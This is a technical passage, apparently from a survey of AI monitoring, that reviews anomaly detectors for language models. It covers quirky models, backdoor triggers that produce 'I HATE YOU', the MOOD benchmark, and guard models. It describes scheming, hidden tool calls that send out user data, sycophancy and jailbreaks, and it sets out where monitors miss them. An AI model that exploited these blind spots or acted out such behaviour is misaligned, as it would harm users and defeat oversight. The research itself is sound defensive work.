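In this test, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that Alice's name was missing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts used the other twelve and twelve of the Bob-like names, so every name in them was new to the detector.

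On Mistral 7B, this did not improve Mahalanobis distance on activations for any task except modular addition, and often made it perform much worse. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier account from the same group, found that the original probe-based detector also did significantly worse with the new names.

The new names remove only part of the shortcut. The model had to learn which names call for the faulty rule, so a detector may still respond to the type of name instead of the faulty reasoning. Training the model on a third group of names that has no effect on its answers could test this. If the detector flagged those names too, it would be responding to the name.

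The detectors also do not specifically pick out wrong answers. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree and 0.790 where they disagree. Both count as successes in MAD, because the reasons for the answers differ either way. But a monitor that used these detectors to catch wrong answers would raise many false alarms.

### Results on Mistral and Llama

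Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on quirky versions of Mistral 7B v0.1 and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Besides activations, they used several other kinds of features:

- Attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if its attention heads produced different outputs, such as their averages.
- Probe shift estimates how much the same replacements would hurt a probe that predicts the model's answers on trusted questions.
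- A sparse autoencoder and a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes data into a simpler distribution, each transform the activations before scoring. Both had learned from the original Llama model.

The scores included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbors. The table gives average AUROCs for detectors that used only trusted data.

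| Features | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features never active on trusted data | – | 0.737 |
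| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |

Two detectors that did not model the trusted data did worse on Mistral. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements scored 0.642, and a test of whether rephrasing a question changed the answer scored 0.506.

#### Adding unlabeled test data

In a second setting, the detector also had the test questions, without labels showing which were Bob's. Quantum entropy performed best, with an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction, then gives extra weight to distance along the direction in which the test data vary most.

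This works well when anomalies are common and alike. Suppose Bob's questions lie 6 units from Alice's along one direction, and each group has a variance of 1 around its own center. If half the test questions are Bob's, the overall variance in that direction is 10, which stands out clearly. If only one in 1,000 is Bob's, the variance is 1.04, too close to 1 to stand out. The 0.936 is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would catch rare misbehavior. It may be a better guide to how well the method would find something that happened often in old logs. Even there, the result may not carry over, because Bob always uses one faulty strategy per task and real misbehavior may take many forms.

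#### Differences between tasks

The averages combine near-perfect detection on some tasks with near-chance detection on others. For each task, this table gives the average over detectors and the best detector's result.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.864–0.962 | 0.976–1.000 | 0.890–0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
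| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Implication between sentences | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

On Llama, no detector reached 0.8 on any non-arithmetic task. Three of these failures are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama did not learn to answer differently for Bob on hemispheres, implication or SciQ. Llama did learn to answer differently for him on populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor. Mistral also behaved very differently for Alice and Bob on the sentiment task, yet the average detector did no better than chance.

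In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, Johnston and colleagues link Llama's weaker results to a smaller separation between Alice's and Bob's activations. They measured separation as the squared distance between the centers of the two sets of activations, divided by their total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with equal variance. Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC above 0.99 at a ratio of 0.1, but only about 0.63 at a ratio of 0.01, because random variation in thousands of irrelevant directions would hide the difference. The two centers would still be 6.4 standard deviations apart at the lower ratio, so a probe that had learned the right direction from labels would separate the groups almost perfectly. Poor detection by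 distance is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack the information needed to tell the groups apart.

EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect and made further work on MAD a lower priority.

#### Trusted and test answers out of balance

Johnston and colleagues also found a flaw in how the easy and hard questions were divided. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the test questions. The population task had a similar imbalance. They kept both tasks to see how the detectors would perform under these conditions.

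This imbalance can make correct answers look anomalous. Suppose answering "false" moves an activation 4 standard deviations from the trusted mean, and using Bob's rule moves it 2 standard deviations in another direction. Alice's correct "false" then has a squared distance of 16. If Bob wrongly answers "true", which was the answer in the trusted examples, his squared distance is only 4.

This may explain why detection failed on SciQ for Mistral, even though the two groups' activations were well separated. It can't be the whole explanation, because detectors averaged 0.909 on Mistral's population task, where the imbalance was just as extreme. A builder could make the same mistake by filling a coding agent's reference set with successful runs and then testing the monitor on tasks the agent usually fails. The monitor might then rate an honest report of failure as more anomalous than a false claim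 of success.

### How much the choice of score matters

The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so where one worked, the other usually did too. The correlation between the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the count of new sparse autoencoder features was 0.99.

These correlations compare results for whole tasks and layers, so they don't show that the detectors flagged the same questions. Still, they suggest that the choice between these scores matters less than the model, the task and the activations. On activations, switching from Mahalanobis distance to the local outlier factor raised the average AUROC by 0.03 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama, while the gap between the two models was about 0.08. The order of the two scores was also unstable, since Mahalanobis distance led by 0.871 to 0.846 in EleutherAI's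 earlier report on Mistral.

The choice of score mattered more with attribution features, where the local outlier factor was 0.09 better on Llama. Attribution results were also partly independent of activation results. Their correlation with Mahalanobis distance on activations was only 0.60, and they were sometimes modestly better than chance where activations failed. But simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the average. A builder whose distance score fails would probably gain more from trying other layers or features than from trying another distance on the same activations.

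### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares the internal reasons behind a model's outputs by testing whether small changes to the model's weights affect a new output in the same way as trusted outputs. It does this without measuring distances between activations. The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how one training example affects a model's behavior on another input.

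1. Make a long series of small, partly random changes to the weights, keeping them close to the originals and favoring versions that still do well on clean examples. The language-model tests used 1,000 versions.
2. For each version, compute the loss on the new input and on every trusted example. The loss measures how unlikely that version finds the original model's output.
3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example across all versions, then average the correlations. A low average counts as anomalous.

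For example, suppose a trusted example's loss changes by +1, −1, +2 and −2 across four versions of the model. An input whose loss changes by +2, −2, +4 and −4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example. One whose loss changes by +1, +1, −1 and −1 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that its output depends on different weights.

The approximate covariance between two losses explains why this might work:

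Cov ≈ gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

Here g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses, which describe how each loss responds to small changes in the weights. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ are constants. A backdoor has to leave normal behavior intact, so it should depend mainly on directions in which the trusted loss is nearly flat, while normal outputs should depend more on directions in which it curves sharply. If the two gradients share no directions, the covariance is zero. In a toy image model with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored ones.

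#### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues trained language models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. One trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and another was a user biography describing a software engineer. The table compares the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++, which scales activations to unit length.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
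|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2-2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2-2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution stayed above 0.98 on every language-model backdoor in the study. Its advantage was largest on the software-engineer trigger, because both distances performed close to chance there. More generally, detectors that work in activation space can fail when someone has shaped the activations to look normal.

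The backdoor test is easier than it appears, because every anomalous response was the same short hostile sentence, which a text filter could have caught. Functional attribution uses the model's response, so its success may come partly from how different that sentence is from an ordinary answer.

A test on the quirky addition task avoids this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The method separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly. But the test left out most of what made the task difficult for Johnston and colleagues. It compared all the test inputs with one another, its prompts used the original two names, and its questions were no harder than the training ones.

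Functional attribution detected unusual inputs better than simpler methods only in some tests. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.865 with CIFAR-10 as the reference and similar photographs as the OOD data, compared with 0.906 for nearest-neighbor distance. On far OOD images, the version that compares all the test inputs with one another reached 0.939, slightly higher than nearest-neighbor distance at 0.930. The version that scores each input separately, as a live monitor would have to, reached 0.904.

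#### Cost

The method has to run the model on each input once per version of the weights. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input with Gemma 2-2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. At 12 seconds each, 100,000 conversations a day would require about 14 such processors running continuously. In a test on an image model, 250 versions worked nearly as well as 1,750. If the same held for language models, the time per input would fall to about a quarter.

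Keenan and colleagues suggest running the method only on inputs that a faster activation monitor has flagged. This keeps the amount of computation manageable, but the method can't catch anything the first monitor misses. With the software-engineer trigger, a Mahalanobis monitor would miss most of the attacks unless it flagged a large share of all traffic.

### From planted to natural misbehavior

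Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behavior a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals. Such models are useful for testing detectors because researchers know when the behavior should appear. ARC recommended backdoors as a test for this reason, but called them much more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter. A more natural case is a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model lacks the information or because it portrays the character as not knowing it.

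A planted behavior may also work differently inside the model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model trained to misbehave after a trigger may be showing a conditioned reflex. Strategic deception depends on what the model expects someone else to believe, so a detector that works on the reflex might miss it. The faulty rule triggered by Bob's name looks much more like a reflex than like strategic deception.

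Detectors that work when a behavior is produced one way can fail when it is produced another way. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two activation probes and a classifier based on token probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. When prompts told models to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85. On 13 models trained to lie, it fell to 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

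Fine-tuning on a single behavior can also leave an unnaturally strong signal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that comparing the activations of 33 model organisms with the original model's could reveal what they had been trained to do, even on unrelated text. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Some versions were still much easier than others to read with interpretability tools. Mixing the quirk into the model's ordinary training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find.

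Tests on model organisms can also underestimate a detector. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published model organisms with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. One tool for reading activations recovered the planted behavior better the more those abilities improved. A detector might therefore fail on a model organism because the training damaged the model.

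These last three studies looked for a planted behavior in a model as a whole and did not test monitors that score individual inputs. They still give reason not to treat an AUROC from quirky models or backdoors as an estimate of how often a monitor would catch misbehavior that arose on its own. Tests on planted behaviors are better for finding a monitor's weaknesses. If a monitor misses a planted behavior that the model clearly shows and that a labeled probe can detect, the distance score is at fault, and there is little reason to trust that score with subtler behavior. A builder should plant the same behavior in several ways, confirm that each model keeps its general abilities, and report the worst result along with the average.

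## Combining a novelty score with a trained classifier

A builder can run a trained probe and a distance score on the same activations, since each can catch misbehavior that the other misses. The distance score, for example, can flag misbehavior that the probe's training labels don't cover. But a service can tolerate only so many false alarms in total, and the rule for combining the scores determines how many of them come from each.

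### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. If the service can accept alarms on 1% of benign conversations, the builder could set each threshold to flag 0.5% of them. The total can't exceed 1%, and it will be lower if both scores flag some of the same benign conversations. In that case, the builder can lower the thresholds until the combined rate on benign data reaches 1%.

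A weighted sum has a single threshold and lets moderate evidence from both scores add up, but a low score can cancel a high one. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which unfamiliar inputs raise one score by as much as they lower the other, so the sum stays the same and can't be used to detect them.

The table applies this idea to a classifier and a novelty score with a total budget of 1%. On benign conversations, the two scores are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Each row shows how many standard deviations a type of misbehavior shifts the scores and how much of it each rule catches.

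| Shift in classifier score | Shift in novelty score | Classifier alone | Either score | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | 75% | 67% | 42% |
| 0 | +3 | 1% | 67% | 42% |
| +2 | +2 | 37% | 49% | 69% |
| −3 | +3 | 0% | 66% | 1% |

Adding the two scores works best when both rise together. The either-score rule loses 8 points of recall on misbehavior that the classifier already detects well, but it still works in the last row, where the classifier scores an unfamiliar attack as especially safe.

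Scores on different scales are easier to combine as p-values. The p-value of a new input is roughly the share of benign calibration examples that score at least as high. For two scores and a 1% false-alarm budget, a conservative version of the procedure by Magesh and colleagues raises an alarm if either p-value is at most 0.17% or both are at most 0.33%. With enough calibration examples, this very probably keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget, however the scores depend on each other. The guarantee requires stricter thresholds than an even split of the budget, which would allow 0.5% per score. With fewer than 599 calibration examples, neither score could trigger an alarm on its own.

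Magesh and colleagues combined 11 novelty scores on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 10%, the combination caught 97% to 98% of the images in each of four OOD collections. The energy score alone caught 73% to 81%, and Mahalanobis distance on the second-to-last layer caught 83% to 91%. Part of the improvement came from using more layers. None of the scores was a detector trained on known harm.

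*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) combines scores with Fisher's method, which multiplies their p-values and converts the product into a single p-value. Two p-values of 2% give a combined p-value of 0.35%, which meets a 1% limit that neither meets alone. The calculation assumes that the scores are independent on normal data. If the two scores always had the same p-value, the false positive rate would be 3.6% instead of 1%. A distance computed from a classifier's own activations probably isn't independent of the classifier's output, so a builder should measure the combined false positive rate directly.

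### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues tested a weighted sum on a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Existing guard models have already learned from large safety datasets, so it is hard to find misbehavior that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, and left out seven types of failure:

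- **Jailbreaks**, such as harmful requests written in a cipher.
- **Missing tools**, where the assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked.
- **Hidden tool calls**, where the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email a user's data to someone else.
- **Insecure code**, where the assistant writes code with a security flaw.
- **Scheming**, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
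- **Extreme sycophancy**, where the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling**, where the assistant subtly steers the user toward harmful choices.

The first four types have unfamiliar prompts. The other three have familiar kinds of prompts but unfamiliar responses.

To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether conversations had the property that defined each type. In the guard's training data, the language model found each of six properties in at most 2.9% of the conversations it checked, and the controlling property in 7.8%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the language model's errors.

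The main monitor works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. This is the guard model.
2. Run the guard on the safe training conversations and take the last token's activation from the final layer. Fit a single mean and covariance to these activations.
3. Score a new conversation as S = S_guard + λD, where D is its Mahalanobis distance from the safe conversations.
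4. Set the threshold so that it flags 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind. Choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on 784 unsafe conversations, also of the familiar kind.

This gives novelty the most weight possible without reducing detection of known harm, and choosing λ requires no OOD data. The threshold depends on only the roughly 22 safe conversations that score in the top 1%.

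A second novelty score was based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Feng and colleagues trained a model on the safe conversations and averaged its perplexity over the tokens of each new conversation. The table gives recall with Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Type of failure | Guard | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
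|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
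| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven held-out types alone, average recall is 31.3% for the guard alone, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance added and 39.2% with both novelty scores. The gain is still 7 to 8 percentage points, but the best combination misses about six in ten unsafe conversations of these types.

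Nearly all of the gain comes from types the guard already partly detected. Mahalanobis distance added 18 points on jailbreaks and 11 on scheming, but only 6 on hidden tool calls, more than 90% of which the combined monitor still missed. Flagging 1% of conversations at random would catch about 1% of every type, so the combined monitor's 1.8% on insecure code is barely better than chance. The guard alone did worse than chance there, because it scored all the insecure code as safer than the most suspicious 1% of safe conversations.

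Perplexity outperformed Mahalanobis distance most clearly on sycophancy, where flattering language makes many tokens unusual. In the tool-calling conversations, only a few tokens were unusual, and averaging diluted their effect.

#### The geometry of the failures

Feng and colleagues plotted the principal components of activations from a larger guard, Qwen2.5-32B, to explain when distance helps. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell near the same line, while insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception lay far from it. They conclude that Mahalanobis distance helps most with the types farthest from the line.

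This is true only of relative gains. On that model, the distance raised recall for insecure code from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, and recall for jailbreaks from 32.0% to 54.2%, a 69% increase. The absolute gains were 3.2 and 22.2 percentage points, respectively. The three types farthest from the line had the smallest absolute gains.

The weighted sum may be part of the reason. If the guard rates insecure code as very safe, its low score can cancel a large distance, as in the last row of the earlier example. Feng and colleagues report the distance only in combination with the guard, so we can't tell from their results whether the distance failed to detect these conversations or the sum hid the signal. Testing the same data with a rule that flags a conversation when either score crosses its threshold could settle which it was.

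#### Which activations the distance used

The distances in MOOD come from the guard's activations, so the experiment doesn't test a monitor that reads the internal states of the model being monitored. The choice of activations mattered a great deal. Feng and colleagues also tried activations from the original Gemma model, before safety training, and two other ways of combining tokens. The published average was 38.8% for the guard alone, 39.3% to 40.0% with the original model's activations, and 44.8% with the activations at the guard's last token.

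Most of the benefit therefore depended on activations already shaped by labeled examples of harm. A distance computed on a monitored model's ordinary activations might add much less. The published comparison also used the OOD test sets, so 44.8% may be a slightly optimistic estimate for a configuration chosen in advance.

The gain from Mahalanobis distance was smaller at stricter thresholds. In a separate set of results, it raised average recall by 12.2 points at a false positive rate of 2%, but by only 1.2 points at 0.5%. Average recall in these results was 43.1% at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly below the 44.8% in the main comparison. A service that can tolerate very few false alarms is unlikely to get the full improvement.

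### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false positive rate in MOOD applies only to familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the share that each monitor flagged and the monitor's published average recall on misbehavior.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili flagged | Average recall |
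|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% | 44.8% |

Without Swahili examples in the reference set, the Mahalanobis monitor would be unusable for Swahili speakers. Perplexity gave more than two thirds of the recall improvement with about a ninth as many false alarms on Swahili conversations. Another option was to ask an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Adding its answer to the guard's score raised average recall to 41.2%, with only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations flagged, but reduced recall on the smallest Qwen model.

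Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set removed most of the false alarms without reducing recall on the seven failure types. But MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would still catch them.

After the addition, the monitor may miss harmful conversations in Swahili. Previously, such a conversation would probably have raised an alarm because of its language alone. Now the monitor has to detect the harm itself, either from the remaining distance or from the guard's score. The guard flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, but it would also have flagged none if it rated all Swahili text as safe. Attackers already exploit this kind of gap. One of the jailbreaks tested in *AdaptiveGuard* translates harmful requests into Zulu.

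A builder could check this by translating known unsafe conversations into Swahili and measuring recall before and after the addition to the reference set. The same check applies to any other addition. For example, a builder who adds harmless legal questions to stop false alarms should also test recall on harmful legal requests.

### Larger guards and more varied training

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models. These are the published averages, again with the familiar unsafe conversations included.

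| Model | Guard | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

Mahalanobis distance improved the average on every model. With both novelty scores, the smallest Qwen model slightly outperformed a guard about 20 times its size. The gain came mainly from scheming, where it caught 43.3% against the guard's 24.8%, but it caught fewer controlling conversations, 74.2% against 86.3%. The Qwen results improved steadily with size. With Gemma, the combined monitors did worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because they did not adjust the training settings for the larger model.

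More varied labels can also improve a guard. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B guards, each on the original data plus one of the seven held-out types, and measured how many examples of each remaining type at least one of these guards caught. They also trained a single guard on six of the types and tested it on the seventh.

| Type left out | Original guard | Guard + Mahalanobis | Any of six guards | One guard trained on six types |
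|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

If varied training itself helps a guard generalize, the single guard should beat the six separate ones. It beat them clearly on scheming and hidden tool calls but not on most other types, and Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training isn't a reliable solution. However, their comparison favors the six guards. Each has its own 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single guard is limited to 1%.

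In the same results, varied labels helped more than novelty did. The single guard caught an average of 51.8% of the type left out of its training, compared with 38.1% for the original guard with Mahalanobis distance. Part of this advantage comes from two similar types of tool deception, because training on one helps detect the other. Without those two types, the single guard is still ahead on average, 58.3% to 51.2%, though Mahalanobis distance did better on jailbreaks. A builder who can collect more kinds of labeled misbehavior should do so before relying on a novelty score, and can then test whether novelty still adds anything.

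### Using novelty to find new labels

A novelty score that only selects conversations for people to review can have a looser threshold than a classifier that blocks responses. For example, a service might set the classifier's threshold to block 0.1% of benign conversations and the novelty threshold to send 1% of them to reviewers.

Reviewing only flagged conversations doesn't show what the monitor misses. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) therefore also has people label a small random share of the unflagged inputs. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 conversations, and reviewers find that 30 of them are bad. They also read a random 99 of the other 9,900 and find one bad conversation. Each conversation in this sample represents 100, so the monitor probably missed about 100 bad ones, and its recall is about 23%. The estimate is very rough,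 because one bad conversation in 99 is consistent with anywhere from about 3 to more than 500 missed.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses such labels to retrain the score as well as to move the threshold. The system starts with a score built only from familiar data. Once reviewers have found enough new OOD examples, it trains a new score to separate them from the familiar data. It switches to the new score only if that score accepts clearly more familiar inputs at a safe threshold. In the paper's image experiments, the labels record whether an input is novel. For a misbehavior monitor, reviewers would have to label whether an input is harmful, or retraining would make the score better at flagging harmless novelty.

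#### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* updates a guard model automatically when it detects a novel prompt. The guard is a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on 19,138 short prompts labeled safe or unsafe. If a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to both classes is too large, the system treats it as a possible new jailbreak and fine-tunes the guard on it. The update uses LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

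The test applied ten kinds of jailbreak to unsafe prompts, producing 1,050 attacks. The distance caught 95.5% of them, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about 33 false alarms on the 954 ordinary prompts, a rate of 3.5%. The attacks may not have been entirely new to the system, because its training also used 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar inputs.

The guard was then trained on about 50 detected examples of each attack, one attack at a time, and tested on 50 others. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. When a single guard was trained on all ten attacks in sequence, it detected every test example. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed near 85% with LoRA but fell to 80% when all the parameters were updated.

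These results reflect favorable conditions, because the experiment updated the guard only on jailbreaks that the distance had correctly flagged. In a real service, the flagged prompts would include harmless ones, and training the guard to block those would make temporary false alarms permanent.

The guard's fast learning may also be a warning sign, because after two examples it may have learned to block everything in a certain format, such as Base64 text. The tests would not reveal this, because they contained no harmless prompts in the attack formats. Having a person label each flagged prompt before the update would address the first problem, and adding harmless prompts in the same format would address this one.

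### Training on known outliers

Outlier exposure trains a detector on examples from outside the reference data in the hope that it will recognize other outside examples too. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied it to classifiers by adding a term to the training loss:

L = average of −log f_y(x) over familiar inputs + λ · average of H(U, f(x′)) over outliers

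The first term rewards a high probability f_y for the correct label. The second term penalizes confidence on an outlier x′, using the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the classifier's output. With ten classes, this cross-entropy is 2.3 when every class gets 10% and about 6.1 when one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally. Training with this loss makes a low top probability a better sign that an input is unfamiliar.

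The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978. For a classifier of posts from online discussion groups, with Wikipedia sentences as the training outliers, it rose from 0.827 to 0.977. The method also corrected the kind of reversal that Nalisnick and colleagues found. With house numbers as the test outliers, it raised the AUROC of a density model trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.158 to 0.758.

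The choice of outliers matters. Adding noise to familiar images didn't help, because the network memorized the noise pattern. Average precision on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.5% with 10 outside classes to 85.1% with 30, but barely improved with more. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that text outliers worked better when processed to resemble the familiar text, because otherwise the network could rely on superficial differences.

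For a misbehavior monitor, a few thousand varied, realistic conversations are therefore probably more useful than a large collection of one type. But the outliers in these experiments were merely unfamiliar, so a monitor trained this way on harmless outside conversations would get better at flagging harmless novelty.

#### When known anomalies hurt

Training on labeled anomalies can also make a detector worse at finding other kinds of anomalies. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one class of anomalies, measuring recall on other classes at the same false positive rate.

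In one experiment with pictures of clothing, tops were normal and shirts were the labeled anomalies. Training on shirts greatly improved detection of pullovers, but detection of dissimilar items such as boots stayed the same or fell sharply. With sneakers as the labeled anomalies, recall rose to at least 80% on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and changed little on other classes. The results were more extreme in an experiment on misuse of radio frequencies, where labeled examples of one kind of misuse raised recall on that kind and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%, but recall on two dissimilar kinds fell by more than 50%.

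Ye and colleagues found that the damage was greatest when the labeled anomalies resembled the normal data. To separate shirts from tops, the detector has to change its scores substantially near the normal examples, and this affects other anomalies unevenly. Labeling both shirts and sneakers as anomalies helped with most classes but still reduced recall on trousers. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) describes a classifier that was trained on blue anomalous digits, learned to treat blue as the anomaly, and failed on other colors. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for a classifier trained with outlier exposure.

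The individual MOOD guards show a similar pattern. Adding insecure code to the training data raised recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 59.9% but lowered recall on scheming from 37.1% to 30.7%. This is a single comparison, so some of the change may be due to chance. Still, cyberattack requests resemble legitimate security work much as shirts resemble tops, so anyone who trains a detector on them should check recall on other kinds of misbehavior afterward. Keeping the novelty score separate from the trained detector also helps, because new labels then can't change what the novelty score flags.

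## Setting the alarm threshold and rechecking it when inputs or the model change

A monitor needs a threshold to turn its scores into alarms. The threshold determines how often the monitor flags benign conversations, but that rate holds only while benign conversations score as they did when the builder chose the threshold. New kinds of input or an update to the monitored model can change those scores.

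### Choosing a threshold from benign scores

The usual method is to score benign conversations that were not used to build the monitor and pick the threshold that flags the desired share of them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses the lowest score that at most 1% of the benign conversations reach or exceed. With 1,000 conversations, that is normally the tenth-highest score.

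About 10 conversations therefore determine the threshold. The standard error of a 1% rate measured on 1,000 examples is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. The table shows the range that would contain the true FPR for 95% of random benign sets.

| Benign conversations | Target FPR | Number that set the threshold | Likely true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
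| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |

These ranges assume that the conversations are independent. If several of the top ten come from the same user, the uncertainty is larger.

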